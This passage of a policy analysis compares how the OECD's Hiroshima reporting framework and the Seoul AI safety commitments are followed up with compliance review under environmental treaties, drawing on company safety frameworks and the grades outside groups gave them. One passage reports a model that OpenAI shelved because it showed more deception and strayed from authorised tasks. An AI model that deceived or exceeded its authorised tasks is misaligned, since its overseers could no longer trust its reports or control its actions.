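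This is a reasonable worry, but the objections came from organisations that would have been scored. Bogen and colleagues point out that many companies report to gain a reputation for responsible practice, which they cannot do if readers cannot tell good practice from bad. Companies with something to hide have a motive to keep readers from telling the difference.

The objection to ranking companies does not apply to checking their reports. Experts review countries' climate reports under the Paris Agreement without ranking the countries. The OECD could do this on a small scale by asking a company to supply a missing detail, or by noting that an answer describes a plan rather than a current practice. It would need more staff, and some companies might leave the framework. But the G7's request for voluntary monitoring does not rule this out, and the pilot rules already allow the OECD to ask for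 more information.

### Version 2.0

After a trial with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026 and described the main changes the next day (OECD, 2026).

The most useful change in version 2.0 is that organisations now answer according to their role. The OECD distinguishes between model developers, application developers that build products on models, and deployers that use AI in their work. The Ruritanian company builds its hospital chatbot on somebody else's model, so under the first version it would have struggled with questions about how it selects training data or protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TELUS Digital had marked several sections as not applicable for a similar reason. The Ruritanian company can now focus on the questions for application developers.

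The OECD also made the questionnaire simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized businesses. Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing each one. The new version covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which the first did not mention.

Organisations can submit reports at any time, but the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September 2026 if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

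These changes address several complaints about the first round. Bogen and colleagues had asked for questions suited to each role and a mix of structured and open questions. They had also recommended that reports show which parts an independent auditor had examined, who did the work and what they found. Version 2.0 should make reports easier to write and compare but no easier to trust, because none of the changes the OECD announced concerns audits or verification.

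### Who pledged, and who reported

By 29 May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version. About half a dozen, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, are well known for training large general-purpose models. A few others, such as the Japanese companies NEC and Preferred Networks, also build language models, though not among the most powerful. Most of the rest use AI or build products with it. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and the online fashion retailer Zalando.

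Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list of pledges. The OECD's public list shows what eight large developers had done by 30 November 2026.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge by 29 May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
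| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Google reported in 2025 and appears to have done so again in 2026. A pledge was not a very good guide to what a developer would do. Anthropic reported without making one, while Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but had published nothing new six months later.

The smaller organisations were no more reliable. By the end of November, only about 20 of the more than 50 that pledged had a 2026 report on the list. At the same point after the first launch, 12 of the 13 companies that had promised to report had done so. Those first companies were large and had policy departments, whereas many of the new pledges came from small firms that may have agreed to take part before seeing how much work it involved. Some of the others may still report, but they have missed the date for the next analysis.

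Even so, the OECD published 35 reports in 2026, up from 25 in 2025, with 31 of the new reports appearing on 2 October. Sixteen organisations appear to have returned and 19 were new. Ten of the newcomers are French, while the first round had no French reports. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so a government can evidently increase participation by recruiting companies at home. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and could try to recruit Meta and xAI. There were still no reports from Britain or Italy in 2026.

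Adobe and IBM belong to the framework's Partners' Community, a group of companies and other bodies that encourages developers to report, but neither had published a report by the end of November.

### Does broader participation cost depth?

The G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced AI. Of the 35 reports in 2026, only about five came from companies well known for training large general-purpose models. A freelance marketplace and a legal research company have no reason to test whether a model can copy itself, so most of the new reports cannot contain much about the most serious risks in the code.

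Reports from organisations such as RATP need not make those from developers such as OpenAI worse, and they may be more useful to Parisians who want to know how their transport operator uses AI. When there was a single questionnaire, any question that was too hard for a three-person consultancy was a problem for the whole scheme. The questions now depend on an organisation's role, so the OECD can in principle keep asking model developers hard questions while giving smaller firms an easier form.

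The first round also suggests that broad participation was not the main cause of thin answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same detailed questionnaire, written with companies like them in mind, and Anthropic still answered most of it with links. The OECD accepted those answers, as its rules allowed. A smaller group of participants would not have changed this, but requiring answers to make sense without links might have.

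Broader participation is more likely to do harm in the OECD's analysis. In 2025 the OECD summarised what "most" or "many" organisations did across a group that ranged from Google to a school. As more deployers join, such statements will reveal even less about the developers whose models carry the greatest risks, and could hide a serious gap at one of them. The OECD now records each organisation's role, so it could analyse model developers separately and compare their 2025 and 2026 answers. It could make that comparison for at least Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have reported in both years.

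## What did AI companies promise at Seoul, and have they kept to it?

Each company that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish its own safety framework, rather than fill in a questionnaire, and to stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risks low enough. Most of the largest developers have published a framework. Several have since weakened the part about stopping, and no official body is responsible for asking them why.

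### The eight commitments

The text the UK government published contains eight numbered commitments. They cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Suppose a Ruritanian company is about to train such a system.

Under commitment I, the company assesses the risks throughout the model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, how people might use or misuse it, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, evaluations by outsiders.

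Under Commitment II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close each model comes to them. Companies usually define these thresholds by what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy has one for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, quotes this policy in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Ruritanian company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", which may include its home government, but the company makes the final decision.

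Under Commitment III, the company promises to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft. Under Commitment IV, it promises to set out an explicit process for when a model reaches a threshold anyway, and to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

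The promise to stop is the strictest in the text, but the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that never wanted to stop could set its thresholds very high and argue that it had complied.

In the other four commitments, each company promises to keep investing in better risk assessment (V) and to give people the responsibility and resources to carry out the earlier commitments (VI). It also promises to tell the public how it is carrying out these commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit (VII). It should still share the sensitive details with trusted actors, such as its home government. The last commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and whether it follows that framework (VIII).

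Two sentences in the introduction matter as much as the numbered commitments. One gives companies until the next AI summit, in France, to publish their frameworks. In the other, companies acknowledge that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and commit to publishing any updates along with their reasons.

### Who signed

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia and Magic, both American, and MiniMax and 01.AI, both Chinese, joined them on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not signed.

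The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included enthusiastic statements from companies and researchers. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the French summit.

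### No official reviewer

Under the Seoul text, companies report on themselves. The text names no reviewer or secretariat, has no complaints procedure, and sets no deadline after the Paris summit. Commitment VIII comes closest to outside review. It requires a company to say whether outsiders check that it follows its framework, but a company could comply by saying that nobody does.

The later summits could have reviewed whether the companies kept their commitments, because they bring together the governments that announced the commitments and many of the companies that made them. But neither the Paris summit, which was the companies' deadline, nor the New Delhi summit in February 2026 is known to have produced a company-by-company review. The text of the commitments doesn't assign a review to the summit planned for Geneva in 2027, though it doesn't prevent the hosts from putting the companies'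 record on the agenda. The UK government's web page for the commitments lists one update since its publication, the addition of new signatories.

The closest thing to official monitoring comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of a series that grew out of the same summits. A November update found that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks. The frameworks varied in scope and detail, and many did not connect a model's capabilities with their possible effects in the real world. These findings are useful for understanding the industry, but they do not show whether a particular company has kept its word.

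### Who published a framework

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a framework by August 2024. Most of the others published shortly before or after the deadline. METR (2025) had found twelve frameworks by March 2025, though xAI's was still a draft.

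The table shows the position at the end of 2025, based mainly on the list of signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
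| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Six or eight of the 20 signatories had failed to do what they promised, depending on how one counts IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the higher number, which includes all three Chinese signatories. Inflection AI never published the framework it had promised.

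Samsung and Inflection AI could perhaps fairly say that they do not build frontier models and so have nothing to assess. That is harder to accept from Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, or from Mistral. The Future of Life Institute includes both among the nine leading developers in its July 2026 index, although it chose the nine partly to represent different regions. It found that neither had published a framework by June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline.

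### What the frameworks contain

No official body reviews the frameworks, so non-profit groups have compared them. METR, which proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, took the gentlest approach. In December 2025, it looked for nine elements in each of the 12 frameworks and quoted the relevant passages, but did not grade them.

All 12 companies describe safeguards for models they release, some form of internal or external oversight, and a way of updating their policies. Eleven say how they will protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, all except Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Seven explain how they will try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters because a company that tests a model half-heartedly may never notice that it has reached a threshold.

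The results on stopping are the most relevant to commitment IV. Nine companies set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development, while Cohere sets neither. Only six of the 20 signatories had published conditions for both of the things they promised to stop doing.

METR records whether a passage is present, which reveals little about how firm it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure firmness too, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, and scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

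The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each company received a score for each criterion, from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two colleagues then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The researchers published the reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which sentence lowered it.

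The scores were low, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent, OpenAI next at 33 and a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it was willing to accept, because most used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe. Eight companies scored zero on looking for unidentified risks. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

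Companies could object that aviation is the wrong comparison. Airlines have had decades of accidents to learn from, whereas AI developers are preparing for dangers that have not yet appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues that frameworks exist because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some risks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. Companies could therefore score much higher by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

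Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account. This casts doubt on Garfinkel's hope that the public could use these documents to judge companies. An outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken a promise to do something "as appropriate".

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looks beyond the frameworks to what companies do. For its latest index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, harm already caused and protection for whistleblowers. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

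Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One of the six areas covers safety frameworks, so the institute's view of them can be compared with the other two assessments.

| Company | METR: conditions for halting | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: framework grade |
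|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release and development | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Release and development | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Release and development | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Release and development | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Release and development | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Release and development | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Release only | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Release only | 16% | D |
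| Nvidia | Development only | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Development only | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Release only | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Neither | 8% | Not graded |

The institute graded frameworks as they stood in mid-2026, some of them newer than the versions the others read.

### Where the graders disagree

The three assessments agree more than they disagree, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead both of the ones that give marks. That agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the institute's framework section uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. SaferAI also discloses a possible conflict of interest, as it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking.

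The assessments differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while the institute puts Google DeepMind ahead both overall and on frameworks. AI Lab Watch, another tracker, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks, where Meta describes possible disasters in more detail and Google DeepMind uses vaguer language. The other two also give credit for work such as safety research, and Google DeepMind publishes more of that. The narrower assessment is therefore more useful for finding out what a company has promised, while the wider ones are better for judging how it behaves.

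Graders can also read the same document differently. METR lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific thresholds in its draft and dropped them from the final version.

An index of this kind is a poor measure of who has kept the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and Alibaba never promised to. The institute says their rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Both companies finished ahead of xAI overall, although xAI signed at Seoul and published a framework.

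The institute reports separately on those commitments, but much of that information comes from the companies. In its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" and could not tell how far Meta had carried out its own. By July 2026, it listed Meta's as "substantially implemented" and xAI's as "in progress". Meta had answered the latest survey, but xAI had not. Some of the change may be real, but the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

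Companies have mostly responded to the grades by answering the survey or ignoring it, but Mistral responded publicly. It told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns.

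Both points are reasonable criticisms of the grade, but neither explains why Mistral has no safety framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework even though it had released open models. If anything, checking a model before release is more important when anyone can download it, because the developer cannot take it back.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

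Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the most capable model it had made. Google published nothing about safety tests that day. About a week later, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, the document in which Google usually reports safety tests, would follow at full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

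On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing document appeared to break Google's promises, including one made at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Fortune also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had examined the model. Google did not answer, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by the campaign group PauseAI.

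Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. The tests had found significant improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's British branch organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME covered the letter when it came out on 29 August. The signatories asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports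 and to adopt a common-sense definition of deployment, so that it could not release a model to the public and still call it an experiment.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that the British institute and other outside testers were among those who had checked the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company then named three of the outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given Gemini 2.5 to the British institute only after the public release.

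Whether Google broke its word depends on the commitment. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of commitment I. Google says that it ran its own tests before release, and the text leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement. The text also sets no deadline for publishing results, so a month's delay is hard to call a clear breach, although safety information is most useful before millions of people start using a model.

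The case on commitment VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain whether and how governments take part in assessing its models. It did not do so when journalists asked in April, and explained only in August, in reply to a reporter's questions. Its answer also showed that the British government had played no part in testing before the release. Government access was already a problem at the time of the Seoul summit, when Computer Weekly, citing Politico, wrote that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the institute early access had yet to do so.

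Google may have named its testers because the parliamentarians could embarrass it. They had to write to the company itself because nobody else could receive a complaint about the Seoul commitments, and no one ever ruled on whether they were right. They could also have chosen other companies. TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had arrived 22 days late. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because its AI laboratory is based in London.

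### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, centred on a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its competitors did.

METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, version 3.0 in February 2026, and four later versions. Stelling and colleagues record that, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally.

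The argument for doing so is that if the most careful developer stops, its competitors will carry on. The world may then be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic had already accepted part of this argument in its previous version, where it said it might lower its requirements if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from its own models "would be small". In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the option of slowing or pausing AI development. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify.

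Reviewers for the institute's index called such changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks generally. In their view, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The institute gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework but still wants the company to reverse the change.

Google DeepMind now allows itself to weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's thresholds apply only if its model would "uniquely" make a disaster possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against the others, each one that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow.

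Commitment IV contains no exception for what competitors do. It partly addressed the competition problem, because 16 companies made the same promise on the same day and each could cite the others' promises. It loses much of that value once companies make stopping conditional on what everyone else does. However, the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons, and Anthropic explained its decision at length. The broad wording of the introduction suggests that this right might extend to the promise to stop, but that is unclear. If it does, a company can withdraw from the most important commitment by publishing an explanation.

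Companies that changed their frameworks quietly have a weaker defence. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found that both companies had loosened their wording without clear justification.

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify the police immediately in certain cases. The August version no longer contained the promise of outside testing, and said only that xAI "may" notify the police. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The thresholds were gone from the final version.

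Google DeepMind's second version set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In the third version, the company compared the pace only with "historical rates". It also stopped naming three internal councils that reviewed decisions, and referred instead to the "appropriate governance function". Companies may have good reasons for such edits, and may be stricter in practice than on paper. But under the Seoul text they are meant to publish those reasons, so an unexplained change is arguably a clearer departure from it than Anthropic's.

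### A release that OpenAI shelved

Companies do sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

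OpenAI's 2025 report to the OECD gave no example of a release that the company had delayed or changed because of its own rules. A public example now exists, and it looks much like the decision that commitment IV describes. It is less clear whether the Seoul commitments influenced it. They concern thresholds for severe risk, and a model can fail an alignment test without reaching one. OpenAI also had its own framework before Seoul. And a model that is prone to deception and strays from its authorised tasks is a bad product, so any company would have a reason to delay it.

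## What would happen to a participant that fell short under each system?

Suppose Ruritania is a party to the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement, the Aarhus Convention and the Framework Convention, which in this example has been in force for several years. A Ruritanian AI developer has pledged to report under the Hiroshima framework and made the Seoul commitments. Under each system, the government or the company is supposed to produce a document, such as yearly figures on chemicals, a climate report, answers to the OECD's questions or a safety framework.

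In one example, the participant never delivers the document. In the other, it delivers a complete-looking document on time, but outsiders have evidence that the document is wrong.

### The report never arrives

Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat would notice the gap and, if Ruritania didn't explain it, pass the case to the Implementation Committee. If the customs office had nobody to compile the figures, Ruritania could get help collecting data. If it still sent nothing, the Meeting of the Parties could name it in a decision, caution it and, in principle, suspend some of its rights.

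The Paris committee would have to open a case. The UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* would then let Ruritania join the discussion, ask in writing for a consultation, and comment on a draft before the committee decides, but not veto the decision. The committee tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, three quarters of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. The strongest decision it can make is a finding of fact that the report is missing.

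Ruritania couldn't avoid other governments' questions by staying silent, either. If a country's transparency report is a year late, the secretariat consults the country and then arranges for it to face questions at the next opportunity. The committee reminded governments of this rule in July 2026. At that time, according to the UNFCCC, 105 of the 119 countries that had to report had submitted everything required. If Ruritania answered the questions and still sent no report, the committee could only keep writing to it, advising it and offering to help with a plan.

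The Aarhus committee also monitors whether countries submit their national reports. It could advise Ruritania, but only the Meeting of the Parties could declare it non-compliant or issue a caution. The Meeting took up compliance cases in 2021 and 2025, so Ruritania might wait years for a formal decision.

The Framework Convention would make the report just as compulsory, but nobody would have to act if Ruritania failed to submit it. Another government could raise the matter at the next meeting of the Conference of the Parties. Ruritania could also ask for help, because Parties must give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" in achieving the treaty's purpose, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. But the convention has no fund to pay for this help.

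The Ruritanian developer has less to worry about. If it never answers the OECD's questionnaire, it breaks a pledge but no rule of the framework. Anyone can spot this by comparing the list of pledges with the list of reports, but the developer faces no penalty. If it never publishes a safety framework, it breaks a Seoul commitment that had a clear deadline, as several real signatories have done, and no official body is required to ask why.

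### The report is wrong

If Ruritanian journalists obtained customs papers showing that the country had imported twice as much refrigerant as it reported, they could not open a case under the Montreal Protocol themselves. They would have to persuade another government to submit the evidence, or hope that the secretariat asked Ruritania about it. Once the matter reached the committee, Ruritania would have to explain the figures, because the real ones might be over its limit. The possible responses would be the same as for a missing report.

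The Paris Agreement makes this much harder. Say the journalists have satellite images of methane leaking from a gas field that Ruritania left out of its climate report. The technical experts reviewing the report might spot the omission, and another government might ask about the field. But the committee cannot open an automatic case once the report has arrived.

The committee would need Ruritania's consent to look at the content, and one false figure might not qualify as a "significant and persistent" inconsistency. Even with consent, the committee would have to work from the expert reviewers' recommendations and Ruritania's own comments, so it could consider the satellite images only if the reviewers had addressed them. It could recommend improvements but not make findings of fact. If many countries left out their gas fields, the committee could tell governments about a systemic problem,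 but it could not discuss any one country's conduct when doing so.

So a government that cared only about avoiding a finding would do better to send the Paris committee a false report than to send none.

Under the Aarhus Convention, a country that falsely reported compliance would risk a complaint from a member of the public. Suppose Ruritania reports that residents can challenge building permits in court, but judges have refused to hear one resident's challenge. She can complain to the convention's compliance committee. She doesn't have to prove that the report was false, because her complaint is about what happened to her. If the committee agreed with her and nothing changed, the Meeting of the Parties could eventually suspend Ruritania's special rights, as it did with Belarus.

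Suppose Ruritania says in its first report under the Framework Convention that people can challenge decisions made by its AI benefits system, but an advice centre has many letters refusing to reconsider such decisions. The centre's best chance of getting the problem addressed is probably the independent domestic oversight body that Ruritania must have. It could also speak at a public hearing, if the Conference held one, or persuade another government to raise the problem. The Conference could make a recommendation, but it would not have to consider the letters.

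In its Hiroshima report, the developer says it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but a former engineer has emails showing that it skipped the tests on its latest model. Under its pilot rules, the OECD could remove the developer from the brand page for giving inaccurate information, but the engineer has no official way to submit the emails and the OECD has no duty to act on them. Removal would be the nearest thing to a finding, though readers would learn much less from a missing logo than from a published explanation.

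Skipping the tests would also be an unusually clear breach of a Seoul commitment, because the promise to assess risks before release does not include the qualifier "as appropriate". Even so, the engineer could only report it to a newspaper or a politician. The developer might deny breaking the commitment, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no one would have the authority to decide whether it had.

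### The six systems compared

The table sets out both cases using the five questions about standards, reporting, review, triggers and responses.

| System | What is the standard? | Who reports? | Who reviews? | What is the trigger? | What response can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Fixed limits on listed chemicals, and yearly figures | Governments | A committee of ten governments, then all Parties | Missing or wrong: the secretariat, another Party or the country itself | Money and technical help, a named finding, a caution, suspension of rights |
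| Paris Agreement | Self-chosen targets and binding reporting duties | Governments | Technical experts, other governments and a committee of twelve experts | Missing: automatic. Wrong: the country's request or consent | Advice and help with a plan. A finding of fact only if the report is missing |
| Aarhus Convention | Public rights to information, participation and justice | Governments | A committee of nine independent members, then all Parties | Missing or wrong: the public, the secretariat, another Party or the country itself | Advice, a named finding, a caution, suspension of special rights |
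| Framework Convention | Broad duties on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Governments | The Conference of the Parties, if it chooses to | None laid down | Discussion, assistance and non-binding recommendations |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | The eleven actions in the G7 code | Companies and other organisations | OECD staff, for completeness only | None laid down, though the OECD may ask for more information | Possible removal from the brand page |
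| Seoul commitments | Eight commitments, applied through each company's own safety framework | Companies | No official reviewer | None | None |

The Paris committee can also take up a matter if a country reports its own difficulties, but a government that knowingly sent a false report is unlikely to report itself.

### A body that has to look

The Paris Agreement and the Framework Convention both impose a legal duty to report, so the different outcomes for a missing report have little to do with how binding the duty is. The Paris committee must normally meet at least twice a year, and it automatically takes up missing reports. Under the Framework Convention, somebody has to call a meeting and somebody has to raise the missing report. A government that does so may annoy another government and gain nothing for itself.

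The OECD has permanent staff who handle every Hiroshima report, but their instructions do not include assessing the contents. The Seoul commitments have no such staff, and a different government hosts each summit, so each host could reasonably assume that reviewing the companies' record is someone else's job.

### Consent given in advance

Governments often resist compliance procedures that can be started without their consent, because they see them as an intrusion. Malgosia Fitzmaurice's chapter *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* distinguishes consent to a single obligation from a general authorisation that covers a series of later acts. A state may also accept an institution's authority because the procedures are fair.

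On that view, an automatic case under the Paris Agreement does not override Ruritania's consent, because Ruritania agreed to have a committee when it joined, and governments then worked out the committee's rules together. The committee must ask Ruritania again only if it wants to examine the content of a report, which is when Ruritania has the most reason to refuse.

Companies, too, could consent in advance. The OECD could ask each organisation, when it submits a report, to agree to respond to any credible evidence that the report is wrong. Some companies might then stay away, which is a drawback for a voluntary scheme. However, a company that objected would have to explain why it was willing to publish its answers but not to defend them.

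### A finding that others can use

A finding gives parliaments, courts and journalists something they can cite without investigating the matter again. Without one, the public has only an accusation and a denial. A finding can also clear a participant, which the developer would want if the engineer's emails turned out to be fake.

Findings can lead to change even when a powerful participant resists them. The article *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes how the EU resisted the compliance committee's findings at the Aarhus Meeting of the Parties, and how the EU's courts engaged with them only selectively. It also treats the EU's reform of its Aarhus Regulation, which applies the Aarhus Convention to the EU's own institutions, as a response to the findings. The reform left gaps, so the committee succeeded only in part.

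None of the three AI instruments provides for a finding about a named participant. The Conference of the Parties might come close if its rules allowed recommendations to a single government. The OECD could publish its reasons for removing an organisation from the brand page. For the Seoul commitments, governments would first have to choose someone to make the finding.

### Help that participants want

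The Montreal Protocol's fund gives developing countries a reason to talk to the protocol's committee, since an honest account of a problem may lead to money for solving it. The Paris Agreement's committee has less to offer because it mainly directs countries to help from other bodies, though countries that lack staff or data may still find that useful.

Help could matter under the Framework Convention too. A small state may have nobody who can tell whether its benefits software discriminates, and a larger one could lend it an expert. If the Conference became known for arranging such help, governments might report their problems more honestly.

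An official body would probably have little help to offer a leading AI developer, however. Such a company employs more specialists than any likely secretariat, and if it skips a test, the reason is more likely to be a release deadline than a lack of skill. Small firms might welcome advice on filling in the OECD's questionnaire, but most of them do not train the models governments are most worried about. Follow-up aimed at the largest developers would therefore have to rely more on findings that a company fell short than the environmental treaties do.

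### Do the AI instruments deserve the name "pledge-and-review"?

Gupta and van Asselt (2017), in *Transparency in multilateral climate politics*, apply the term to the Paris Agreement, where countries set their own targets and others review their progress. Each of the AI instruments has a different part of this arrangement.

Of the three systems, the Seoul commitments most closely match the "pledge" part of "pledge and review", because each company sets its own thresholds, much as countries set their own climate targets. Only non-profit groups such as METR and the Future of Life Institute do the reviewing, and no company has to answer them.

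The Hiroshima framework collects reports but includes hardly any pledges. The organisations that made pledges in 2026 promised only to report, not to make their AI systems safer. The OECD analyses the reports together rather than individually.

Governments negotiated most of the Framework Convention's duties together, so it is closer to an ordinary treaty with a reporting requirement. The exception is a Party's declaration on how it will deal with private companies, which is a kind of pledge because each government chooses its approach and must later report on it. The Conference has yet to write the rules that will determine whether anyone reviews the report.

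### The case for calling them early forms

Pledge-and-review in climate policy also began with very little review. The 1992 climate convention required countries to adopt policies and report on them, but the committee that now follows up on missing reports came more than two decades later. The AI instruments may likewise be an early stage of a system with stronger review.

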